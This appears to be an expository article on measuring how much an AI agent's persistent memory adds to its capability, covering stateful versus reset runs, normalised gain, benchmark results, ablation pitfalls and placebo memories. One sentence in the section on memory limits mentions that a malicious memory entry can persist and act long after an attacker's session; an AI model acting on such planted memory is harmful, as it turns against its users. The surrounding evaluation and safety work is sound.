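# Measuring how much capability an agent's persistent memory contributes

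## What persistent memory is and what it means to measure its contribution

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as querying a database or editing a file, and reading the result of each before taking the next. Many agents also save notes as they work. These notes make up the agent's persistent memory, which is information it saves outside the model in one task or session and can use in a later one. An agent with useful notes can do better on its fortieth task than on its first, even though the model hasn't changed. Measuring how capable the agent is, or may become, therefore requires working out how much of its performance comes from the model and how much from its memory.

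*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which an agent has to answer forty questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The agent gets no description of the tables, and the table and column names are deliberately obscure. It may run up to fifteen exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it runs fewer. The eighth question asks for the number of verified purchases in the electronics data. If the agent kept notes on the first seven questions, it already has a record that the code for electronics is g2, that the reviews are in a table called g2_reviews, and that a 1 in the vrf column marks a verified purchase. It then needs only one query. Without those notes, it would need two or three because it would have to find the names again.

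### From one task to the next

An agent's base model is the trained language model inside it. Training set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, and those weights stay fixed while the agent works. Beyond what it learned in training, the model can use only the text in its context window, such as the instructions, the current question, and the results of recent actions. The window has a maximum length, and a new session normally starts with a fresh window. To keep information after a session ends, the agent needs a memory store, which may be a folder of files, a database, or a page of notes that the agent's software inserts at the start of every task.

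Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes the simplest kind of store, a directory of files that persists between sessions. In its example, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. The model first lists the directory and finds two files, one for service guidelines and one for refund policies. It opens the guidelines file, which adds the text to its context window, and offers to draft a reply that follows the guidelines. The model can also create, edit and delete files during other tasks.

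Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes this cycle as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the agent receives an input x, and the retrieval procedure R selects whatever seems relevant from the store M. The model π turns the input, the retrieved text and the current goals g into an action a. The procedure U then updates the store based on that action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward r. A good update procedure adds new entries, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries. Because the agent both reads from M and writes to it, one bad note can do damage for a long time. The note influences an action, and the record of that action is then stored too.

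Writing, retrieving and using a memory can each fail separately. The agent may never record a fact it later needs, its search may miss a fact that is in the store, or the fact may reach the context window without influencing the answer. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four conditions: the store preserves the record, the agent gains access to it, the agent uses it in its reasoning, and the result improves. Only the last is a contribution to capability, and counting stored notes or successful searches cannot establish it.

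### Events, facts and procedures

Agent designers usually divide memory into episodic, semantic and procedural types. These terms come from cognitive science, where Tulving distinguished memory for events from memory for facts in 1972 (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., *Always-On Agents*, 2026).

- An episodic memory records an event: the user corrected the date format on January 5.
- A semantic memory records a fact: this user wants the day before the month.
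- A procedural memory records a way of doing something: a tested script that carries out one routine in the game Minecraft.

All three examples follow Du, and the first two also show how one kind can turn into another. After three corrections on three different days, an agent (or its developer) may replace the three events with the one fact. The fact is shorter and applies to every future date, but it no longer carries the evidence behind it, and if the agent generalised too early, the mistake also affects every future date. The same record can also be either a fact or a procedure, since *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* classifies a record by how the agent uses it at retrieval. A line stating that electronics prices are in cents is a fact when the agent reports it and a procedure when the agent takes it as an instruction to divide by a hundred.

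### Stored text and changed weights

Developers can also make a model learn from experience by training it further, which changes its weights. This differs from keeping notes, even when both lead to the same behaviour. A person can read, correct, date or delete one entry in a memory store without changing the others. Experience trained into the weights is spread across a great many numbers, so it is hard to find or remove, and further training may damage unrelated abilities. But an agent can effectively forget stored text, because as the store fills up, an old entry can drop so far down the search results that the agent never sees it.

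The difference matters to an experimenter because a store can be emptied, copied or swapped in seconds without changing the base model, whereas undoing a change of weights means going back to an earlier version of the model. Persistent memory can be as simple as a transcript. Some of the agents that Asawa and colleagues tested keep the whole transcript of earlier tasks in the context window, which counts as persistent memory because it brings information from one task into another without altering the weights.

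### The gain

To measure what persistent memory contributes, an experimenter runs the same agent through the same series of tasks twice. In the stateful run, the agent keeps what it saved from earlier tasks. In the reset run, the experimenter removes everything saved from earlier tasks before each new one begins. The gain on a task is the stateful run's score minus the reset run's score.

In the database example, a correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the fifteen queries that the agent used, and a wrong answer scores 0. If the agent used one query with the notes and three without them, it would score 0.93 and 0.80, so the notes would add about 0.13 on that question. If it needed only two queries without the notes, they would add about 0.07.

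Stateful scores alone don't show how much memory contributes, even if they rise over the series, because later questions may happen to be easier and a strong model can score well throughout without learning anything. The subtraction deals with both problems, because a question's difficulty for a given agent and the base model's existing ability affect both scores and cancel out. The store is still empty on the first task of a series, so *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), a study of research agents that uses the same subtraction, leaves that task out of its average.

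Benchmarks that combine several kinds of task need a common scale. Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement that the reset run leaves:

normalised gain = (mean stateful score − mean reset score) / (maximum score − mean reset score)

An agent that averages 0.8 without its notes and 0.9 with them has achieved half of the possible improvement, so its normalised gain is 0.5. This ratio needs careful interpretation because the same 0.1 increase, from 0.2 to 0.3, gives a normalised gain of only 0.125.

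Gain can also be negative. After the twentieth question of the database task, the experimenters rename one table, split a date column in two, and add a new price column while leaving the outdated one in place. An agent that keeps relying on its old notes will query the wrong tables and columns, and may do worse than an agent that has to look everything up.

The definition does not specify what the experimenter removes. An agent's saved state may include notes, conversation history and files left behind by its tools, and a gain measured by wiping all of it at once cannot be attributed to any one part. With an external store, the experimenter can block only writing, block only reading, or clear the contents. In every case, the model, the tasks, the amount of text in the context window and the amount of computation should stay the same. This is easy to get wrong. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent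 LLM Inference* (2026) reports that its original switch for turning memory off also changed where the program ran and which evidence it used.

### A property of the model, the store and the tasks together

The gain from a memory store depends on the base model and the tasks as well as on the store itself. If P(m, s, T) is the score of base model m with store s on tasks T, and ∅ is an empty store, then the gain is P(m, s, T) − P(m, ∅, T).

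What a memory contributes depends most obviously on the task. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that has stored a visit to a web page showing a project's budget. The stored page helps with a later question about the budget but may not help with other questions. They therefore report a profile of a memory's effects across tasks instead of a single score. Even that profile holds only for a particular reader (the model that uses the memory) and particular surrounding text.

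Memory's contribution also depends on the model, which is less intuitive. A model that would have found the answer unaided gains little from a note containing it, and the note may distract it. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on software bugs and found that the same memory system helped the three weaker models and hurt the two stronger ones. So a gain measured with one base model does not carry over to its successor, even if the successor inherits every file. The rest of the agent's software matters too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the result of removing a component depends on the configuration it was removed from. A statement such as "this memory adds ten points" is incomplete until it names the model, the tasks and how stored text reaches the model.

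### Why a limit on memory needs a measurement

There are reasons to want such limits. DeChant (2025) argues in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* that memory of past events will improve a broad range of agents' capabilities and bring significant new risks. Ding and colleagues describe how a malicious entry can stay in a memory store and take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. A memory cap restricts how much an agent may store, how much it may read back, or how long it may keep what it stored. Anthropic already suggests measures of all three kinds to developers, but as precautions in running the tool, not as ways to limit capability. These caps are set in tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) or days, and neither is a unit of capability. The notes that saved the database agent its extra queries fit on one line, so a cap of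 ten thousand tokens would not exclude them. Chen and colleagues condense records of 55,000 to 170,000 tokens into documents of about 270, so a cap tight enough to exclude the full record may still let its useful content through. Time limits have the same weakness. An agent that lost its notes on the database every night could recover those facts with a few queries in the morning, while an agent whose notes took months of trial and error would lose far more. A cap in tokens or days is a limit on capability only where someone has measured how the gain from memory changes with tokens or days, for the model and tasks in question.

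### Four experimental designs

Researchers use four kinds of experiment to study the gain and its causes. The most direct is memory ablation, in which the experimenter disables all or part of the memory, keeps everything else the same and runs the tasks again. In the second kind, the experimenter substitutes a placebo memory, which has the same form and length but contains irrelevant material or notes from another task. This tests whether the agent benefits from what its notes contain or merely from having extra text in front of it. Chen and colleagues, for instance, gave their agent a summary of an unrelated task. In a memory transplant, the experimenter gives a store written by one model, the writer, to another agent, the reader, that lacks the experience behind it. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) compares a reader's score on an inherited store with its score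 on a store that it wrote itself. In the fourth kind, the experimenter varies either the capacity of the store or the read budget, which is the amount of stored text that the agent may bring into its context for one task, and tracks how the gain rises, levels off or falls as the limit increases.

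## Experiments that compare the same agent with and without memory

The measured gain is reliable only to the extent that the stateful run and the reset run match. Both need the same model version, settings, instructions and tools, and the same limits on steps, time and tokens. The stateful run starts with an empty memory store, and the experimenter repeats it with the tasks in other orders. If an agent averages 0.55 in the stateful runs and 0.40 in the reset run, and the maximum score is 1.00, its normalised gain is (0.55 − 0.40) / (1.00 − 0.40) = 0.25.

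A complete reset is difficult because agents leave information in more places than their notes. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) requires every memory-off run to have a new session and working folder, and to share no history, cache or memory store with any other run. If the agent's software can't turn memory off, the run gets its own empty store. Some coding agents also load an instruction file from the project folder at the start of each session, so a leftover file could pass information along even with the official memory feature disabled.

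Repeating the stateful run matters because the order of tasks can change its score. Asawa and colleagues ran most of their systems five times, usually in different orders, but ran the reset version only once for each system and task. Their margins of error for gains on individual tasks are the same as those for the stateful scores, so these margins leave out any noise in the reset run. That noise can be large. In their poker task, four systems that all used GPT-5.4 won between 81 and 142 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) in their reset runs, without any memory. Differences in the surrounding software may explain part of this spread, but it is wider than the spread in the same four systems' gains, which ranged from −38 to +2.

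### Tasks with something to discover

The database questions described earlier make up one of six domains in *Continual Learning Bench*, which has 301 problems. In the software domain, the agent fixes nineteen bugs in two Python projects and can learn where the important code is and which test commands work. In the radio monitoring domain, it reads ninety scans of a frequency band and must report every channel that transmitters use, including channels that are currently silent. In the sales domain, it makes five-year forecasts for three furniture stores but sees only one store's data from the past year at a time. In the disease domain, it estimates survival rates from five studies with different column names and sampling biases. In the poker domain, it plays 120 hands against opponents with fixed habits, such as one that calls every bet.

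Asawa and colleagues accept a task only if it meets three conditions. An agent starting afresh must score well below the maximum, the problems must share structure an agent can discover, and earlier problems must provide feedback that helps with later ones. Two or three domain experts then check that the task is realistic and that an agent with memory would improve at it. These conditions rule out stringing together questions from existing benchmarks, which are usually independent of one another.

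The researchers tested twelve systems, each pairing one of five models with one of six methods for retaining experience from earlier problems. The simplest method keeps the full history of those problems in the context window. In the Notepad system, the model keeps updating a page of structured notes. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a playbook after each problem. Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents, continue a single conversation and compress it as it grows.

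The table gives the normalised gain, in per cent, for six of the twelve systems. The averages are as published, and the figures for each domain are calculated from the published totals.

| System and model | Sales | Radio | Database | Software | Disease | Poker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71 | 24 | 25 | 23 | 7 | 3 | 25.4 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 65 | 35 | 44 | 6 | −13 | 7 | 23.9 |
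| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 75 | 23 | 11 | 8 | 16 | −25 | 18.2 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 42 | 20 | 36 | 27 | −3 | −2 | 20.2 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 57 | 38 | 24 | 7 | −2 | −4 | 20.1 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 13 | 0 | 7 | 18 | 13 | 0 | 8.6 |

The best system achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. This figure slightly understates how well it learned, because some of the maximum scores can't be reached. A perfect score on the database, for instance, requires answering every question correctly, including the first, without any exploratory queries.

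Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. It was also much cheaper than ACE with the same model, at $18.40 for a full run against $62.80. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched the full history, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Notepad scored slightly higher than the full history (9.4% against 6.2%, with overlapping margins of error). The series are also short, at 12 to 120 problems, and keeping the full history would be much less practical over months of work.

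Results vary a lot around the averages. The Notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain of any system on sales, but at poker it won 202 fewer big blinds with its notes than without them.

The few later results don't show larger gains with newer models. In late November 2026, the public leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain still listed the original twelve systems, even though other leaderboards on the same site included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures on Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard differ somewhat from the paper's. The full history and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, tie for the highest gain at 24.1%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gains 22.4% and the full history gains 18.9%. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 4.2% (ACE) to 12.5% for four memory methods with Claude Opus 4.8. Mem0 averaged 10.3%. It gained 41% on software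 but lost 2% on the database, where it had gained 36% with GPT-5.4. The two studies may have set Mem0 up differently, so the change of model may not explain the difference.

Plain history also loses its advantage when tasks are mixed. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) combined all six domains with 97 banking tasks in a single series. Across four models, a system that chose which past experience to use for each problem, and in what form, scored higher than one shared history and cost 65–72% less.

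### What carries over when conditions change

A system can gain by adapting quickly to its current situation or by bringing something useful into a new one. Asawa and colleagues separate the two at the points where a task changes, for example when a new poker opponent takes over. On the first problem after a change, only earlier experience can help, and they call the gain on these problems stability. On the problems that follow, the agent can also use feedback it has received since the change, and they call that gain plasticity. If f is the fraction of all problems that fall in a group, then

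stability = f(first) × [stateful − reset, on first problems] / [maximum − reset, on all problems]

plasticity = f(later) × [stateful − reset, on later problems] / [maximum − reset, on all problems]

Stability and plasticity add up to the normalised gain. The Notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest stability, while the full-history systems and Claude Code had the highest plasticity. ACE and full-history GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, so nearly all of their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

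The stability figures are based on few observations. The poker task has five stages, so only five of its 120 hands count towards stability, and the result of a single hand depends heavily on the cards. The transcripts are more informative about what goes wrong. In the fifteenth disease study, an agent had notes from earlier studies about variables, such as family history, that were missing from the new data. It decided that the patient groups defined by those variables didn't apply, gave all 28 groups the same survival estimate, and scored close to zero.

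### Facts that only memory can supply

An agent without notes can still answer most kinds of questions in *Continual Learning Bench*, but less efficiently or accurately. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduces MERIT, a benchmark in which half of the tasks are impossible without memory. It covers customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, and groups sessions into sets of four to six. For example, a customer and the agent might agree on a partial refund in one session, and the customer asks the agent not to pay it yet. In a later session, the customer asks for the refund without repeating the amount. The agent succeeds only if it calls the refund tool with the right amount.

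Two safeguards ensure that the figure can come only from memory. An automatic leak check confirms that the planted fact appears neither in the later session's inputs nor in the initial database, and that no other fact in the set has the same value. The benchmark also counts a success only if the database goes from wrong to right during the session being scored. The researchers added this rule because, in early trials, some agents paid refunds as soon as the customer mentioned them, so the later session began with the work already done and the agent still got credit for remembering.

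Without memory, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on none of the dependent tasks, in all nine combinations of domain and difficulty. It succeeded on 83–100% of the independent tasks, so it could use the tools well enough. On the easiest dependent tasks, which require a single fact, every type of memory raised the success rate to between 55% and 100%. Some success rates fell to 30% when a task required several facts.

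The types of memory differed most when a fact changed between sessions. Searching old records by similarity of meaning gave success rates of 0.35–0.70, because the search returned the outdated value alongside the current one. A summary that a model rewrote after every session gave 0.70–1.00, and a fact store that overwrote old values gave 0.75–1.00. A hybrid of search and the fact store did worse than the fact store alone. The details of each system mattered as much as its type. When Mishra and Mishra replaced a summary that simply cut off text with one written by a model, success on changed facts in customer support rose from 0.00 to 1.00. In the same domain, the search-based memory scored 0.45, 0.90 and 0.75 in three runs that differed only in their random seed.

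The agent often failed to use the right note even when it was in the context window. The search-based memory returned the current value in 55 of the tasks with changed facts, but the agent acted on it in only 30, an Ignore Rate of 45%. The true rate may be lower, since the automatic check sometimes misses a value that the agent has reformatted. In the transcripts, agents given two conflicting values sometimes averaged them, asked the user, or picked the old one. A test that checked only whether the search found the right record would have counted all 55 tasks as successes.

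Mishra and Mishra also calculate how much success each type of memory buys for its cost:

gain per dollar = (success with memory − success without) / (cost with memory − cost without)

An easy customer support session cost $0.00046 without memory, $0.00066 with the fact store and $0.00126 with full transcripts of earlier sessions. The fact store raised the success rate from 0 to 1.00 for about $0.0002 more, a gain of 4,839 per extra dollar. Full transcripts gained between 1,222 and 1,741 per extra dollar, depending on the domain, and were never the most economical choice. The most economical memory was not always the most effective. In personal assistance, the fact store had the best gain per dollar with a success rate of 0.80, while search reached 0.90. For someone worried about what an agent can do, the success rate matters more than the price, especially when a session costs a fraction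 of a cent.

### Why gains range from near zero to total

Mishra and Mishra made half of their tasks depend on an earlier session. If memory raises success on those tasks from 0 to 0.90 and makes no difference to the others, the gain over the whole set is 0.45. If only one task in ten depended on an earlier session, the same agent with the same memory would gain 0.09. The task designer therefore largely decides how big the gain can be. *Continual Learning Bench* has a similar bias because it includes only tasks on which memory ought to help. Neither benchmark estimates how much memory contributes to an ordinary week's work.

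Gains are much smaller when an agent can find the information it needs in its current environment. In *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents*, Bi, Hu and Nasir (2025) tested a web agent called Altrina on 112 everyday tasks using copies of eleven popular websites. Each of its memories recorded the state of a page, the agent's goal, the action it took and what happened next, and the agent retrieved memories from pages similar to the current one. Averaged over five models, memory raised the success rate from 40.3% to 44.1%, a normalised gain of about 6%. Memory had a bigger effect on efficiency, cutting the average number of steps from 25.2 to 20.2 on tasks the agent could complete, so how much it seems to matter depends on which score the experimenter reports. Bi and colleagues don't specify whether the stored actions came from earlier attempts at the same tasks, which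 makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement would extend to new ones.

*TIDE* (2026) shows how strongly the structure of a task affects the result, although it measures working memory within a single task and not persistent memory. Its score, the area under variation (AUV), rewards agents for solving more tasks and for solving them sooner. If Pₜ is the fraction of tasks solved by step t, and T is the last step that counts, then

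AUV = (1/T) × Σ (Pₜ + Pₜ₊₁)/2, summed from t = 0 to T − 1

The Memory Index is an agent's AUV when it can see its earlier steps minus its AUV when it can see only the task and the latest observation, with AUV given here on a scale of 0 to 100. On household tasks in AlfWorld, a text-based world, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.9 with its earlier steps and only 0.7 without them. The agent sees only part of the house at a time, so it has to remember where things are. In FrozenLake, a grid puzzle in which every observation shows the full board, the same model scored 75.0 with its earlier steps and 73.3 without them. Phi-4-reasoning scored much lower on FrozenLake with its earlier steps (48.8) than without them (70.7), perhaps because the redundant text distracted it.

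The gain also depends on what kind of experience an agent can store. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent using the model Mistral Large solved 6.4% of 97 tasks without memory. Memory of its own experience added 3.9 percentage points, and memory of instructions added 10.6. With stored instructions, the agent solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory. This second comparison favours memory because the agent's score without memory on those tasks is zero by definition, although it might have solved a few of them in a fresh set of attempts without memory.

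Finally, the gain from memory can change as the series goes on. *Memory as Belief* (2026) divides each series into stages and finds that some memory methods do worse than no memory at certain stages. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model repeatedly condensed its stored text. The memory helped at first, then helped less, and eventually the agent did worse than it would have without memory. Averaging over the whole series or stopping it early would hide these changes.

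### Memory alongside supplied skills

Many agents also come with skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and reference material for a certain kind of work. A skill and a memory may contain the same procedure. For example, if an agent already has a skill with a good method for analysing X-ray diffraction data, notes from its last successful analysis may add little. Researchers can mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other if their experiment doesn't control for both.

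Dong and colleagues therefore plan to test every combination. Agents work with no skill, with a skill that an expert selected for the task, or with a library from which they must choose for themselves, and in each case with memory off and on. Let P be the average score in a given condition. The difference

[P(skill, memory) − P(skill, no memory)] − [P(no skill, memory) − P(no skill, no memory)]

shows how the skill changes the gain from memory. A negative value would suggest that the two overlap, and a positive one that each makes the other more useful. The design covers eleven models in four agent programs, with three repeats of each combination, for a total of 3,168 runs.

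The experiment's results aren't out yet. It has only four research tasks so far, two in materials science and two in biology, so estimates of the average effect will be imprecise. When memory is on, the agent can use records of successful completions, so the experiment may measure how well an agent repeats past work more than how well it transfers a method to new work.

### Choosing the baseline

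Experiments usually compare an agent that has memory with the same agent without it. This rules out the model's existing ability and the difficulty of the tasks as explanations for a gain. The gain could still come from the extra text that memory adds, so ruling that out requires a comparison with a placebo memory, which adds text without the useful content.

"No memory" can also mean either no memory at all or only the basic memory that many agent programs already have. A developer who adds a more elaborate system needs the second baseline to tell whether it improves on the program's own memory. In *SCLATE* (2026), which tested ten models, every memory configuration beat having none at all. But an added memory system scored lower than the program's own memory in 11 of 50 comparisons, which a study with only the first baseline would have missed.

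A full-history baseline gives the agent a complete, unedited record of what happened earlier. If a memory system can't beat this baseline, the comparison gives no evidence that its way of organising information improves performance, though it may still save money. The baseline can also help distinguish a failure of memory from an agent's reluctance to act on what it remembers. When Mishra and Mishra tested Claude Opus 4.8 on refunds whose amount had changed, it succeeded only 75% of the time with full transcripts, while the three models in their main experiment always succeeded. In its failed runs, it quoted the amounts from memory but then asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier confirmation of what the customer had claimed.

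Fixed retrieval is a more modest baseline, in which a simple search returns a set number of old records that nobody has edited or merged. Comparing a memory system with this baseline separates the benefit of access to old records from the benefit of processing them. On changed facts in customer support, MERIT's search-based memory scored 0.70 and its rewritten summary scored 1.00. The score without memory was zero, so access to the old records accounts for 0.70 of the summary's gain, and the remaining 0.30 comes from keeping the information up to date.

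An equal-compute baseline gives the agent without memory the same resources that the other agent spends on writing, searching and reading its notes, which it could use for extra attempts or longer reasoning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that researchers can mistake the effects of extra computation and larger context windows for the effect of memory. Setting the same limits for both runs, as Dong and colleagues do, is a weaker control, because one agent may use much more of its limit than the other. Neither Asawa and colleagues nor Mishra and Mishra give the agent without memory this extra computation, though both report costs. The extra computation would hardly matter for MERIT's dependent tasks, because an agent cannot work out a refund figure that appears nowhere in the session. It could matter much more for fixing bugs or forecasting sales, where a second attempt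 might help as much as notes.

All of these baselines measure improvement, and an agent can improve a lot while still doing the task poorly. In the disease domain, the Notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest stateful score of the twelve systems but the largest raw gain, because its reset run scored even lower. Asawa and colleagues therefore also compare every system with one fixed reference, the score of GPT-5.4 without memory. On that measure, the Notepad averaged only 3.5% across all six domains, compared with its normalised gain of 18.2%.

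## Errors in memory ablations and the controls that expose them

A memory ablation with a sensible baseline can still give the wrong answer, because software faults and lucky runs don't show up in a table of scores. In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, Hochan Son and colleagues report that several of their early comparisons seemed to show that memory helped. After they corrected four errors, they could no longer detect a benefit.

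The system divides the work of answering a question among several agents. It saves the reasoning behind each answer in a database and adds it to the prompt when a similar question comes up. The ablation switches this recall on or off. Over eight datasets of about 100 questions each, recall raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.1 to +4.6), so memory may have helped or done slight harm. Recall also lengthened the prompts, which increased the model's peak cache size by about 2%.

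### Four conditions for a valid ablation

A memory ablation is valid only if the memory runs when it is switched on. Son and colleagues discovered that their system had been saving reasoning but never reading it, so both halves of every earlier comparison had run without memory, and any difference between them had some other cause. The program gave no warning because its developers had written it to continue when a component failed. For example, when a component for reordering search results failed, it left the old order in place. To catch such failures, the researchers count how often each component runs, print the count with the results, and reject any run in which it is zero. They also send one test query with memory on and one with it off. Recall must appear only in the first. Testing only the "off" setting isn't enough, since a disconnected database also returns nothing.

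*Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of an agent that tests mobile apps, has a related problem. One of its comparisons needed a single-agent version with the same memory. The code for that version called the multi-agent program and then changed the label in the results, so we can't tell from the records whether a single-agent version ever ran.

**Runs have to be independent.** Son and colleagues' database retrieves old reasoning by its similarity to the current question, so a second run on the same questions retrieves the agent's own previous answers. Before one run, all 100 questions already had reasoning in the database, which held 48,915 records for 2,856 questions. On one dataset, the team had three pairs and three triples of runs with the same code and questions, and in all six groups the score rose with each run. If order made no difference, the chance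 of that would be (1/2)³ × (1/6)³, or about 0.0006. Clearing the records before each run lowered the score on one dataset from 0.295 to 0.228. Experimenters can detect this contamination before a run by searching the memory store with the test questions and checking for any close match.

The two versions of an agent compared in a memory ablation should differ only in memory. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, memory appeared to raise accuracy by 37 points, but the team had fixed the code that reads the chosen letter from the agent's answer in only one version. With the same code in both, the gain was one point. To check for unintended differences, researchers can compare the requests that the two versions send to the server, which should differ in exactly one field.

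Comparing requests doesn't reveal differences in timing. In all eight pairs, the run with memory went first, and the later runs without memory had more technical failures (23 against 7, out of 794 questions). A failed question scores zero, so the extra failures inflate the measured gain from memory. Dropping every question that failed in either run shrinks the gain from 0.015 to 0.003. The researchers can't tell whether the memory setting, the order or the time of day caused the extra failures, and they recommend alternating which run goes first.

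In a ninth dataset, a server outage hit the end of the run without memory, which had 17 failures against 1 in the run with memory. Memory appeared to add 7.1 points, but excluding the failed questions changed the difference to −0.6 points. Son and colleagues had left this dataset out of the average because its questions came from the same sources as three of the others. Including it would have moved the overall interval to between +0.001 and +0.065, making the outage look like a statistically significant benefit of memory.

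Differences in the agents' instructions can also produce a difference in their results. Liu, Guo and colleagues withdrew a comparison in which the agent with memory had a schedule of new screens to visit while the agent without memory repeated its original route. The first agent would have reached more screens even if its memory had done nothing.

**A memory effect has to exceed the variation between runs.** Son and colleagues repeated runs with the same code, questions and random seed, and the scores on two datasets had standard deviations of 0.046 and 0.052. About 95% of such runs would fall within 0.09 to 0.10 of the average, and every difference from a baseline that the team had planned to report was smaller than that. They had been estimating their uncertainty by resampling the questions within a single run, which leaves out variation between runs and gave margins about half as wide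 as they should have been. Repeating each configuration and measuring the spread of its scores exposes this error.

Much of this noise seems to have come from the contamination, since the standard deviations fell to 0.003 and 0.007 once the team cleared the records before each run. Noise in single runs also matters less for the final result of +0.015. That result averages the differences between the two runs on each question, so anything that shifts both runs equally cancels out.

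Son and colleagues found four errors but may have missed others. They say their corrections moved scores in both directions, which suggests they weren't adjusting the system until it gave the answer they wanted. That is reasonable, but the problem of run order remains, and all of this evidence comes from one system.

### Why unrelated questions can't show a benefit

Son and colleagues argue that their result was almost inevitable because each question in these datasets comes with its own evidence or stands alone. Knowing when the studio behind *My Neighbor Totoro* opened doesn't help an agent work out who shot down a British Army helicopter. If the experimenter leaves the old records in place, the agent can retrieve its own answers to the same questions, but once they are cleared, it can retrieve only reasoning about other questions, which doesn't help.

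The researchers checked this by applying the system's search rule to six of the datasets. Recall could have returned something for only 24% of the questions. Some of those matches were spurious, because the questions shared standard instructions. Without that shared text, matches on one dataset fell from 10% of questions to 1%. On MMLU-Pro, 86% of questions had a match because many use the same subject vocabulary, but accuracy on those questions was 1.2 points lower with recall than without it.

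The questions with no match serve as a control. Memory couldn't have affected them, so a clear difference there would have pointed to another error. The difference was +0.009 (interval −0.007 to +0.026). On the 138 questions where recall could have returned something, it was −0.012 (interval −0.073 to +0.046). Only these 138 questions test whether the memory works, and there are too few of them to give a clear answer.

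Son and colleagues conclude that a memory benefit measured on unrelated questions is more likely to be an error than a real effect. This is convincing for systems that look up old reasoning about similar questions, but less so for agents that store general advice, such as the answer format a grader expects, because such advice could help with any question in the set. Testing the kind of recall that Son and colleagues built requires tasks that share something, as in *Continual Learning Bench* and MERIT. MERIT also includes a leak check, which confirms that the needed fact is available only from memory.

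### Placebo memory

Even a gain that meets all four conditions may come from having more text in the prompt rather than from the information in that text. A placebo memory helps distinguish these two causes.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses two such controls. The researchers trained a small model to keep notes in ordinary files during four kinds of long task: shopping, fixing software, searching for information and developing machine-learning models. When the context window fills up, the agent's software replaces its contents, and the agent has to rely on its files. At the first replacement, the researchers split a run into three copies. The first kept its notes, the second had its files emptied, and the third received notes of similar length from another task of the same kind. Everything else stayed the same, including the random state for generating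 the model's responses.

Blank notes lowered the success rate by an average of 14.1 percentage points and shuffled notes by 11.5, and both lowered it in all four kinds of task. Blanking the notes isolates the effect of their contents, because the agent still has the files and can still read and write them. Shuffling the notes tests whether the agent needs the ones from this particular task, but the result is harder to interpret because wrong notes can mislead the agent as well as deprive it of the right ones.

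Comparing blank notes with shuffled notes measures how much generic content helps. In shopping tasks, blank notes lowered performance by 29.4 points. Shuffled notes lowered it by no more than 16.7 points in any kind of task, including shopping. Notes from a different shopping task therefore preserved at least 12.7 points, perhaps because they recorded steps that work for any purchase.

These figures apply only to runs in which the agent had written notes before the first replacement, so the average effect over all runs would probably be smaller. The notes also last for only one task. Each shopping task does, however, have six sessions, and the software erases the conversation between sessions.

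Luo and colleagues also show that removing memory from an agent trained to use it can exaggerate how much the agent needs it. When they restricted the trained agent to a single notes file, its success rate on shopping tasks fell from 97.1% to zero because it kept trying to write to other files. An agent trained under the same restriction learned to put everything in the one file and averaged 41.8% over the four kinds of task, compared with 54.4% for the unrestricted agent. The drop after a sudden restriction measures how much the agent depends on its current habits, and retraining may recover part of the lost performance.

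A plausible wrong memory can preserve almost all of the benefit. Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, tested this in video models by replacing a stored memory at the moment the model reads it. They calculate how much of the benefit survives:

recovery = (score with substitute − score without content) / (score with correct memory − score without content)

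WorldMem, which generates Minecraft scenes, retrieves earlier frames to keep the world consistent. Replacing those frames with ones from the wrong place in the same video preserved 94.1% of the benefit in image quality, while frames from an unrelated video of a different landscape preserved 43.7%. So WorldMem depends heavily on the general surroundings and very little on the exact place. An on/off ablation would have shown only that memory helps a lot.

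By contrast, the score of SAM 2, which tracks objects through a video, fell from 0.926 to 0.182 when it received another object's memory. This was about the same as its score with an empty memory (0.173). By the formula above, the wrong memory preserved only about 1% of the benefit.

The result also depends on the choice of placebo. In another experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, a memory from a different scene preserved 93% of the benefit, while random values preserved almost none. A researcher who had tried only random values would have concluded that the model needed the correct memory. These are video models, so the percentages don't carry over to agents that read text, but an agent's designer must also choose between meaningless filler and believable notes from another task.

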